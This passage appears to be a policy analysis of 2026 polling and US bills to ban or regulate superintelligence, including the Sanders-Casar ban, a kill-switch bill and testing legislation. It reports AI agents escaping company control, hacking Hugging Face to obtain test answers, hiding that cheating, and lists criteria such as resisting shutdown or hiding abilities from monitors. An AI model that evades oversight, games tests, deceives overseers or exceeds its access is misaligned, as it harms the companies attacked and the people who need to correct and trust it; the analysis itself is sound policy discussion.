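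That is a reason to examine the questions rather than discard the answers. The June survey weakens the case for a ban but still confirms that 82% want proof of control first. The Future of Life Institute published its full report along with a flattering summary, and asked independent researchers to run more studies. Several did within a year, and they found the same widespread worry and support for rules, but less support for stopping.

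### The choice that these polls leave out

The case for a tool-only policy is that people can have the benefits of AI without AGI. The polls described here address parts of that claim. In the February poll, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop the system, while 11% preferred to give AI more independence for the sake of speed and scale. Of all the poll questions, this one is probably the closest to asking about tool AI, but a company that believed it could build a controllable AGI would also agree with the 77%.

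Annenberg's figures suggest that promising medical benefits would be popular. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). For education, 29% expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one, and for jobs, 12% and 58%. A campaign that promises AI tools for every classroom and office would have to persuade people that these tools are different from the AI they already dislike.

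A direct test would ask voters to choose between two laws. The first would permit AI for purposes such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, as long as people made the important decisions, and would ban autonomous AI that matches human experts across most kinds of work. The second would allow both kinds of AI if they passed safety tests. Voters would also hear a serious objection to each law, that the ban might delay some cures and leave China to go ahead, and that the tests might fail to detect a system nobody could control. Pollsters could vary the objections to see which one changed people's answers. If most voters still chose the first law, campaigners would have much better evidence of support for their policy than any majority they can quote now.

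These polls also covered only Americans, so they are a poor guide to opinion in Britain or Canada, where ControlAI has collected its signatures and where voters may think quite differently about technology companies and China.

### How much voters care

A politician can safely ignore a view that most voters hold but few vote on. The 74% of voters in the June survey who expected AI to become a more important political issue were predicting where politics would go, not stating their own priorities. Mousicos suggests that fear of AI could steer the midterms, but a candidate can't tell from a voter's opposition to superintelligence whether it matters more to that voter than rent or healthcare. None of the results above ranks AI against such issues. Extinction may be a particularly weak motive, since the Seismic Foundation found that it comes last among people's worries about AI.

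Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 adults in early spring and again in summer 2026, which provides a little evidence about how firmly people hold their views. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. So people had real opinions about AI, but many of those opinions shifted within four months. Views on superintelligence, which Annenberg did not ask about, are probably less stable, since fewer people have had a reason to form them.

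Opposition to local data centres grew much faster than demand for AI regulation. Between the two surveys, the share of adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Local officials can refuse to approve a data centre, and residents can see who made the decision. Voters have a much harder time punishing anyone for failing to ban a system that doesn't yet exist.

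Neither party had much of an advantage on AI before the midterms. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% thought neither party could do a good job. A candidate could see an opportunity to win over voters whom neither party represents. A more cautious candidate might notice that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet the Democrats had gained almost no trust from it.

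## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, while most of the autumn polls were still under way. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI and create a federal department to regulate the remaining AI. *Congress*, a Food & Water Watch petition supporting the bill, lists it as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. Sanders's office has published the full text and a section-by-section summary. The sponsors initially defined superintelligence more broadly than the final text does, and the difference could determine whether the bill also bans AGI.

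### Why the sponsors want it

Sanders and Casar had announced the bill on 3 September, before its text was ready. Their press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies heavily on that summer's accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that AI had escaped their control and hacked into other companies' systems. In July the public learned that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that this happened during a safety exercise, in which the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment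 and then tried to hide their cheating.

Those agents were not superintelligent in the usual sense, so a ban on superintelligence alone would not have prevented the break-in. The bill's pause and its rules on dangerous capabilities are more relevant.

The sponsors also want to hold the companies to their promises. Meta had said that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology exceeded their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The pause resembles these commitments, but the permanent ban goes further, because the companies had offered to stop only until they had adequate safeguards.

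### What a developer would have to do

If the bill became law, a company training a model with 10^25 or more operations would have to stop immediately. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) cites the bill's section-by-section summary for this threshold. Aguirre uses the same threshold, but only to require companies to report their training runs. The threshold is about half the number of training operations he cites as an estimate for GPT-4, so the pause would cover every leading general-purpose model since 2023.

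Work could resume once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials, advised by a board of AI experts, would monitor the system throughout for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of any they found. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

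The length of the pause therefore depends on how quickly the government can set up a department, rather than on any discovery about how to control AI. A president who disliked regulation could leave posts empty and, perhaps unintentionally, keep the industry's largest projects shut for years, while one in a hurry could fill the posts and publish undemanding rules within months. The companies would lobby for quick, undemanding rules.

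Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would have stopped data-centre construction until Congress passed another law to protect the public from AI. The September bill would require only one act of Congress, but it would leave far more decisions to officials.

More efficient training could produce a very capable model below the threshold, a weakness Aguirre concedes in his own caps on computation. The pause wouldn't apply to that model, but the ban would if the model met the definition of superintelligence.

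### "Precursor characteristics"

Casar drew attention to a part of the bill that may affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence does. It deals with AI that shows "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's list of these includes the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means giving the designer significant extra help.

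The available accounts describe differently what happens to such a system. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. In the sponsors' one-page summary, the department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. The three accounts are compatible if a company has to remove the capability before it can get approval. The difference matters to a developer whose model deceives its testers, because the developer can retrain the model and try again if the law requires removal, but may have committed a crime by building it if the law bans the model outright.

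A regulator would also have to decide whether the rule concerns what a model can do or what it tends to do. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a novelist asks for one, so a rule against the capacity to deceive would cover almost every language model in use. A rule against models that deceive their operators unprompted would cover far fewer, and it would have applied to the OpenAI agents.

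Self-modification is just as hard to define. It could mean rewriting the software that runs the model, which is one of the campaigners' main fears, or saving notes that change how an assistant responds later, as many harmless products do.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

An individual who broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors say this is similar to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government would dissolve a company that did the same, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

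ControlAI's British bill would punish individuals more harshly than the American act but would only fine companies. The largest AI companies might accept even an enormous fine in exchange for superintelligence, but they could not see dissolution that way. But dissolving Google because of one training run would also shut down a search engine and an email service that billions of people use, so prosecutors might be reluctant to ask for it. If nobody expects the government to dissolve a company, the threat won't be much of a deterrent, so the prison terms may deter companies more.

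### Three systems under two definitions

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems that could easily be modified to reach that level. The summary seems to have been available by 3 September. Press accounts of the bill released on 23 September leave out "match". Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Stan, who links to the bill's text, reports that a system must beat human performance in *most* domains or tasks to qualify. Sanders and Casar probably narrowed the definition while drafting the bill.

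Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

Neither wording specifies which humans a machine has to match or beat. Suppose a model beats the average adult at 70 of 100 tasks but the best specialist at only 20. It exceeds human performance in most tasks by the first comparison but falls well short by the second. Campaigners who speak of superintelligence usually mean a comparison with the best humans. If the department chose the average adult instead, even the narrower definition would cover many systems that most people would call AGI.

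The table shows how both wordings and the pause apply to three systems. The future agent is the imaginary one described earlier, which matches but does not outperform the best specialists.

| System | "Match or exceed" across a broad range | "Exceed" in most domains | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Legal | Legal | Not affected |
| A leading general model of 2026 | Arguably illegal | Probably legal if the comparison is with the best specialists | Affected |
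| Future general agent | Illegal | Legal if the comparison is with the best specialists | Affected |

The pause is unlikely to cover AlphaFold, which outperforms every biologist at predicting the shapes of proteins but does only that one task, and which Google DeepMind trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. Other medical models are harder to classify. If a company adapted a large general-purpose model to help doctors read scans, the product would be narrow, but the underlying model would be over the threshold, so the pause might well apply. A small model that designs viruses to attack harmful bacteria would be under the threshold, but the same skill might help someone design a weapon, and Sanders's office cites the recent use of AI to create new viruses as a danger. That model could therefore have a precursor characteristic even though it is the kind of specialised medical tool that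 campaigners like.

The leading models of 2026 arguably do a great many tasks about as well as people. Because the sponsors' summary uses the word "match", an official could decide that one of these models was already superintelligent, and the department would then have to supervise the destruction of a commercial product. Sanders and Casar almost certainly did not want that, since they proposed to pause advanced AI and then license it. The words "exceed" and "most" make such a model less likely to count as superintelligent, at least if it is compared with specialists.

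The clause on disempowerment probably wouldn't apply to it either, because hacking into one company is much less than defeating a government. However, the summary gives "undermining the U.S. government" as an example, and an aggressive prosecutor might argue that a model able to run a very effective propaganda campaign could do that.

The future agent would be illegal under the summary, because it matches the best specialists at nearly everything. Under the narrower wording, it could be legal until a small improvement took it past the specialists in most fields. Its developer would still have to wait out the pause and get a charter, which might be refused if the agent could rewrite its own software.

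A passive version that only answered questions would get no better treatment, because the definition concerns how well a system performs, regardless of its autonomy. The company couldn't escape the broader definition by switching off a capability that a customer could easily restore.

### How close it comes to a tool-only policy

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and was enthusiastic about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". The bill would not pause AlphaFold or most specialised software. It is a tool-only policy in the broad sense, because it would prohibit superintelligence and still allow a large class of tools.

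Unlike Aguirre's proposal, though, the bill doesn't make autonomy part of its main test. It would ban a machine that outperformed everyone at most tasks, even if the machine were perfectly obedient. A small agent that acted entirely by itself would be legal as long as it wasn't too capable and showed none of the precursors. The bill addresses control mainly through those precursors and its rules on shutdown. During the pause, it would also stop large, passive models that Aguirre's scheme could license.

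Whether the bill would ban AGI permanently depends on its definition of superintelligence. If the definition uses "match or exceed", the bill would do so, as a strict tool-only policy would. If it uses "exceed" and takes the best specialists as the standard, the department could approve AGI. The version unveiled on 23 September is therefore best described as a ban on superintelligence combined with a pause and mandatory standards. A legislator who wants only the standards has a reason to write a different bill.

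### Permanent, with no conditions

Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban with no test for lifting it, whereas the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Congress could still repeal the law, but a company with convincing evidence of safety would have to persuade Congress and the president to change it. Under a conditional prohibition, the company would only have to meet conditions already in the law.

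A good reason to leave the conditions out is that a company worth a trillion dollars could probably find some scientists to vouch for its plans, and then argue that it had met the conditions.

But the bill probably loses some support because its ban is permanent. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, just over half of the people who wanted developers to hold off from superhuman AI would accept it once it was proven controllable. A permanent ban isn't what they asked for, though they might still prefer it to no ban.

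Even some of the bill's endorsers seem to be in this position. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Both statements fit a conditional prohibition at least as well as they fit the bill.

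### Who endorsed it, and who held back

Scholz and Uribe were among several current AI company employees and experts who supported the bill, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz, who said he was not speaking for Google DeepMind, thought that the "most likely outcome" of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Because both men work for companies the bill would restrict, their endorsements make it harder to dismiss the ban as something only outsiders want. They don't show that many of their colleagues agree. More than 1,200 employees had signed the July letter on pacing, but that letter made a much milder request.

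The environmental group Food & Water Watch brought in a different constituency. It is asking people to press their members of Congress to support the bill, and its petition cites leading scientists who put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity above 10%. The petition combines the permanent ban with the pause on advanced AI, without mentioning that the pause would begin much sooner.

Brendan Steinhauser, the chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' fears but criticised the bill. He said that they "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He did not say which parts he would change. Earlier in September he had called for Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the "reckless competition" between their countries, so he may object that the bill would have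 the United States stop first and negotiate afterwards. If the Alliance won't endorse the bill, legislators who are less worried about superintelligence are unlikely to.

On the day of the launch, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who sits on the House committee on competition with China, asked only for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The standards would be mandatory, but Khanna's published statement does not mention a ban.

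### Whether the United States should stop first

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. They worry that Chinese developers would carry on and overtake American ones. The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. But the domestic pause would begin immediately, whatever China did.

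Roll Call quotes Casar's reply that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for compulsory safety rules, but it doesn't deal with China, because an American rule could still leave Chinese companies free to build what American ones could not.

Sanders answered the objection more directly. He pointed out that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had worked out a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and thought "we can do that again now". The comparison shows that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology. It doesn't support stopping first, because the United States was still deploying new missiles in Europe during the negotiations, and both sides gave up weapons together under inspection.

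The sponsors could make a better case for the United States pausing first. A government still racing to build superintelligence will have trouble persuading another to renounce it. A short pause would also do less harm to the United States if it has a comfortable lead, as Trump maintains. But the bill sets no maximum length for the pause, and a lead that could last through a six-month pause might not last through three years of arguments over staffing a department. An amendment tying the length of the pause to progress in talks with China would address much of this objection, although it would give Beijing some influence over when American companies could resume work.

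The bill also relies on export controls, which could help or hinder negotiations. The United States could offer to relax them in return for a verified ban. If it tightened them without such an offer, China would have a stronger reason to develop its own chips and less reason to trust American intentions.

### What has happened since

The bill has a number in each chamber, which shows that its sponsors formally introduced it in both, but there seems to be no report of a committee hearing or a vote by early December 2026. A quick hearing in the House was unlikely because members were due to be away until after the elections. Reporters at the launch named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors.

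The Associated Press gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder AI rules. Sanders and Casar must have known this. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives see a ban as a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress. Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now", and the bill gives them something specific to support or reject. If that was its main purpose, the positions candidates take before 2028 will measure its success better than a vote in 2026.

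Every bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar will then have to reintroduce theirs, and could specify which people a machine must outperform before the ban applies.

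## Other responses in the US Congress

Many members of Congress who fear losing control of AI have not called for the ban that Sanders and Casar propose. Some want the government to test the most powerful models, and others want an off-switch, mandatory standards or an agreement with China. Republicans co-sponsor the three main bills, none of which would prohibit superintelligence. Congress has not passed any of them.

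| Response | Who proposes it | What it involves | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Developers submit their largest models to government tests | In a Senate committee |
| Off-switch | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | The government can order a shutdown after a serious incident | In a House committee |
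| Mandatory standards | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Developers face audits and must disclose risks and incidents | In two House committees |
| Agreement with China | Representative Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Both countries accept inspections and safety standards | A public appeal to Trump and Xi |
| No halt | House Speaker Mike Johnson (Republican) | American companies carry on, so as not to lose the race | The House leadership's position until January |

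### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, about three weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence came out. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of these characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work by itself for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
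- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

This is close to Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A passive machine that outperformed every human at every task would not count, although the Sanders-Casar bill would ban it. The imaginary agent described earlier would count if it could also rewrite itself to escape oversight. Sanders and Casar probably borrowed from Hawley's text, since their summary shares several of its phrases, but they dropped the autonomy requirement.

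A system that met Hawley's definition would still be legal. A company's duties depend on how much computation it used to train a model, and they begin above 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause. The developer of such a model would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, if asked, give the department the model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves). A company that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

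The department would run classified tests, using teams of attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. They would look for signs that a model might escape control, deceive its operators, help a foreign enemy or threaten critical infrastructure. The bill also asks the testers to estimate the risk of "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Laboratory tests can detect a model hiding its abilities, but they can't show how many people will lose their jobs.

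Under the bill, a company can release a model if it takes part in the programme and supplies what the department asks for, apparently even if the model performed terribly. Release doesn't depend on approval, although an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* described the programme as one of "testing and approval".

The tests are meant to inform Congress. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would also propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization", a surprising phrase in a Republican senator's bill. Aguirre would also monitor hardware to enforce his caps on computation, so a later Congress that wanted a tool-only policy could use much of what this programme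 built.

This may be why the bill appeals to people who want to go further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its old name, reviewed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The review called it "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophe and found only a handful of small issues.

One weakness of the bill is that its threshold would be hard to change. The energy secretary could propose a new one, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution that became law. As training became more efficient, the companies would have a strong reason to lobby against an update.

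Hawley presented the bill as a check on large technology companies, whose risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported", according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was then warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, showed no further action by June 2026. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

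### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would make the largest AI companies keep the ability to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to act. A company could appeal, but it would have to obey in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown could be reversed. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead have officials supervise the destruction of a superintelligence.

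Four kinds of event count as serious:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring system.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

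Only the third requires any harm, so the government could step in when a model resisted shutdown but had not yet hurt anyone. It could not act on a prediction, because the bill requires the department to find that an incident has already occurred. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the power more broadly, as one to shut down models that the government "deems too dangerous". Acting after an incident might be soon enough for today's agents, but Aguirre would say that it is too late for a superintelligence, which by then may be able to stop anyone from using the switch.

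Lieu's office said the bill addresses the problems exposed by the OpenAI breach, but this is doubtful because the bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that an agent attacking a real company has left the test, but OpenAI's lawyers would have a reasonable counterargument.

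The definition of a covered company leaves a bigger gap. It applies only if training the system cost more than $100 million in computing and the company earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers earns nothing from customers. Even a product released in March would have no revenue from the year before, unless officials treated it as a new version of an older product. The newest and most capable systems could escape the rules for months. Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. Only Congress could change the exclusion for testing, which is in a different definition.

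People who disagree about superintelligence support the bill. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Moran says AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and that people must keep the ability to control it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that good brakes would let American companies go faster. ControlAI's Connor Leahy calls the bill "a great step in the right direction" but says addressing the risk of extinction from superintelligence will take more work. The Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser, who later declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban, also support the bill.

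The lawmakers can all easily support an off-switch because it doesn't require them to agree on what companies may build. Lieu's office also cites the AI Policy Institute's June poll as evidence that voters want one.

A more practical reason for the bill is that the government's current powers are poorly suited to regulating AI models. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. With a clear statute, companies would at least know when officials can intervene and how to appeal.

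Lieu has pressed Congress to pass the bill quickly. In August he said that it had to get "across the finish line this year" because models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). After the elections he argued that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new members take their seats. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

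### Mandatory standards in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would set federal rules for frontier developers on disclosing risks, submitting to outside audits and reporting incidents. Of the proposals in the House, it most clearly represents the alternative that poll respondents preferred to a ban. It would probably satisfy fewer of them than the pollster's description did, because an audit does not guarantee that AI will stay under control.

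The hardest dispute has been over state law. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding their own substantive obligations in these areas. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan published a new outline on 19 November that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, but the revised bill text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu, who would reject a federal ceiling on state rules, is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

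Democrats had been arguing over how to regulate AI since before the summer's accidents. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that wanted to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping regulation. The first group can point to its Republican co-sponsors, which any bill will need while Trump is president. But Democrats who expect their party to control the House in January have less reason to accept Republican terms in December.

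### Khanna and an agreement with China

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Khanna called for inspections and safety standards. The same week, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported, and repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Khanna's proposal would allow superintelligence to be built as long as both countries meet the standards, but it could also lead to a ban. A treaty prohibiting superintelligence would achieve little unless each side could check the other's data centres, and inspectors who had learned to verify a safety standard could probably help verify a prohibition. Sanders and Khanna want different treaties but would have to solve many of the same problems first.

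Supporters of either treaty also have to worry about chips unknown to inspectors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in early December that people had smuggled the company's most powerful AI chips into China.

### Republican leaders and the case for waiting

Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In mid-September some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until the House had passed safeguards. In a letter quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), they wrote that "reasonable minds may disagree" about the details, but not about the need to act. Johnson rejected a moratorium the next day. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated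 Press story, described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence".

Johnson argues that the United States would lose the AI race. This is a serious objection to a halt that binds only American companies, but a much weaker one to the Kill Switch Act, because a company can install an off-switch and keep developing AI. Moran makes roughly this case for the bill to other Republicans who want American AI to advance.

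Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants federal law to override state AI laws, Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been waiting in his committee, although nobody has shown that he is blocking it. Opponents of regulation are not the only ones who want a single national rulebook. Lieu has asked companies whether they would prefer one set of federal rules or fifty sets of state rules, and he accepts that a reasonable federal standard could displace some state laws.

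Hawley, Moran and Obernolte show that Republicans in Congress are not united behind their leaders on AI. Their bills would not ban superintelligence, but they would give the government some say over a technology that Johnson mainly discusses as a race. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) saw a broader willingness to regulate but no quick way to turn it into law.

### What the midterms changed

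Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026, in the first midterm campaign where AI was a prominent issue. They will run every committee from January. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they had doubts about the industry's huge spending.

Trump is still president after the elections and can veto bills, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, that would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of many Republicans.

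They could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, mentions this route in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill, such as one for defence. This would suit a short measure such as the Kill Switch Act much better than a permanent ban and a new federal department. Mills thinks the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", and that a crisis could produce enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

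### What incoming leaders plan to do

Most of the Democrats who will set the agenda have talked about AI without promising to do anything specific about superintelligence. Reuters reported several of their plans just after the election:

- Chuck Schumer, who expects to become Senate majority leader, made protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres one of his priorities.
- Trahan will push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law making clear that companies can be responsible when their AI causes harm.
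- Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".
- Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies.

Lieu, who wrote the Kill Switch Act, comes closest to making loss of control a leadership issue. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so he will help decide what the House does next. But his bill would regulate how companies respond when they lose control of a system, and would still allow them to build a superintelligence.

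The demand for a ban comes from less senior Democrats. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day one". Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also promoting the Sanders-Casar bill, but thinks it remains to be seen whether moderate Democrats will support it. Schumer's focus on electricity bills is understandable, since voters can already see what they pay and opposition to data centres has grown faster than demand for AI regulation.

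The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats have also been debating how to move quickly. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a bipartisan select committee to hold hearings on national security, workers, children, elections and critical infrastructure. There is a practical case for one, because the three main bills went to four different committees. But with so many subjects, it could easily spend little time on superintelligence.

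The change of control may matter soonest in hearings, which don't need Trump's signature. In October Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in ways its designers did not intend. As members of the minority, they had no power to compel answers, but from January Democratic chairs will be able to compel testimony. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath.

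## Where the leading AI developers stand

Any of the bills in Congress would mainly affect a handful of companies. The leaders of most of them now publicly agree that AI is advancing too fast, and want to slow down without stopping. None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft seems to have endorsed a ban on AGI or superintelligence. But Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which would prohibit superintelligence for now.

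### What each company is trying to build

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft openly name superintelligence as a goal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind prefer other terms, but they are working towards systems that a strict tool-only law would also forbid.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A law against AI that is both autonomous and generally expert would therefore forbid the company's main project. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to have made him more cautious about speed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its training. He later said on a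 podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around its new abilities.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes about "powerful AI" rather than AGI. In a 2024 essay he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work by itself for days or weeks, which makes it at least as capable as the hypothetical system described earlier. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, and Anthropic's limit is the promise that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which leaves Anthropic to judge the evidence and make the decision.

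Google DeepMind made AlphaFold, the clearest example of tool AI, and is also trying to build AGI. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis backed a slower pace in September 2026. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Hassabis did so "more cautiously" than Altman and Elon Musk. In late November the company credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Amodei asked Congress the next day for a legal limit on AI improving AI.

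Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. That summer Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and contrasted it with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work. He set no limit on how capable or autonomous this AI could become, although AI that serves each user's own aims sounds like a tool.

Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in 2023 and announced xAI less than four months later. The company, now part of SpaceX, was meant to help people understand the universe, an aim that implies no limit. When Amodei called for slower development, Musk replied "Dario is right", Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*. Meanwhile, SpaceX has been increasing its spending on AI.

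### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

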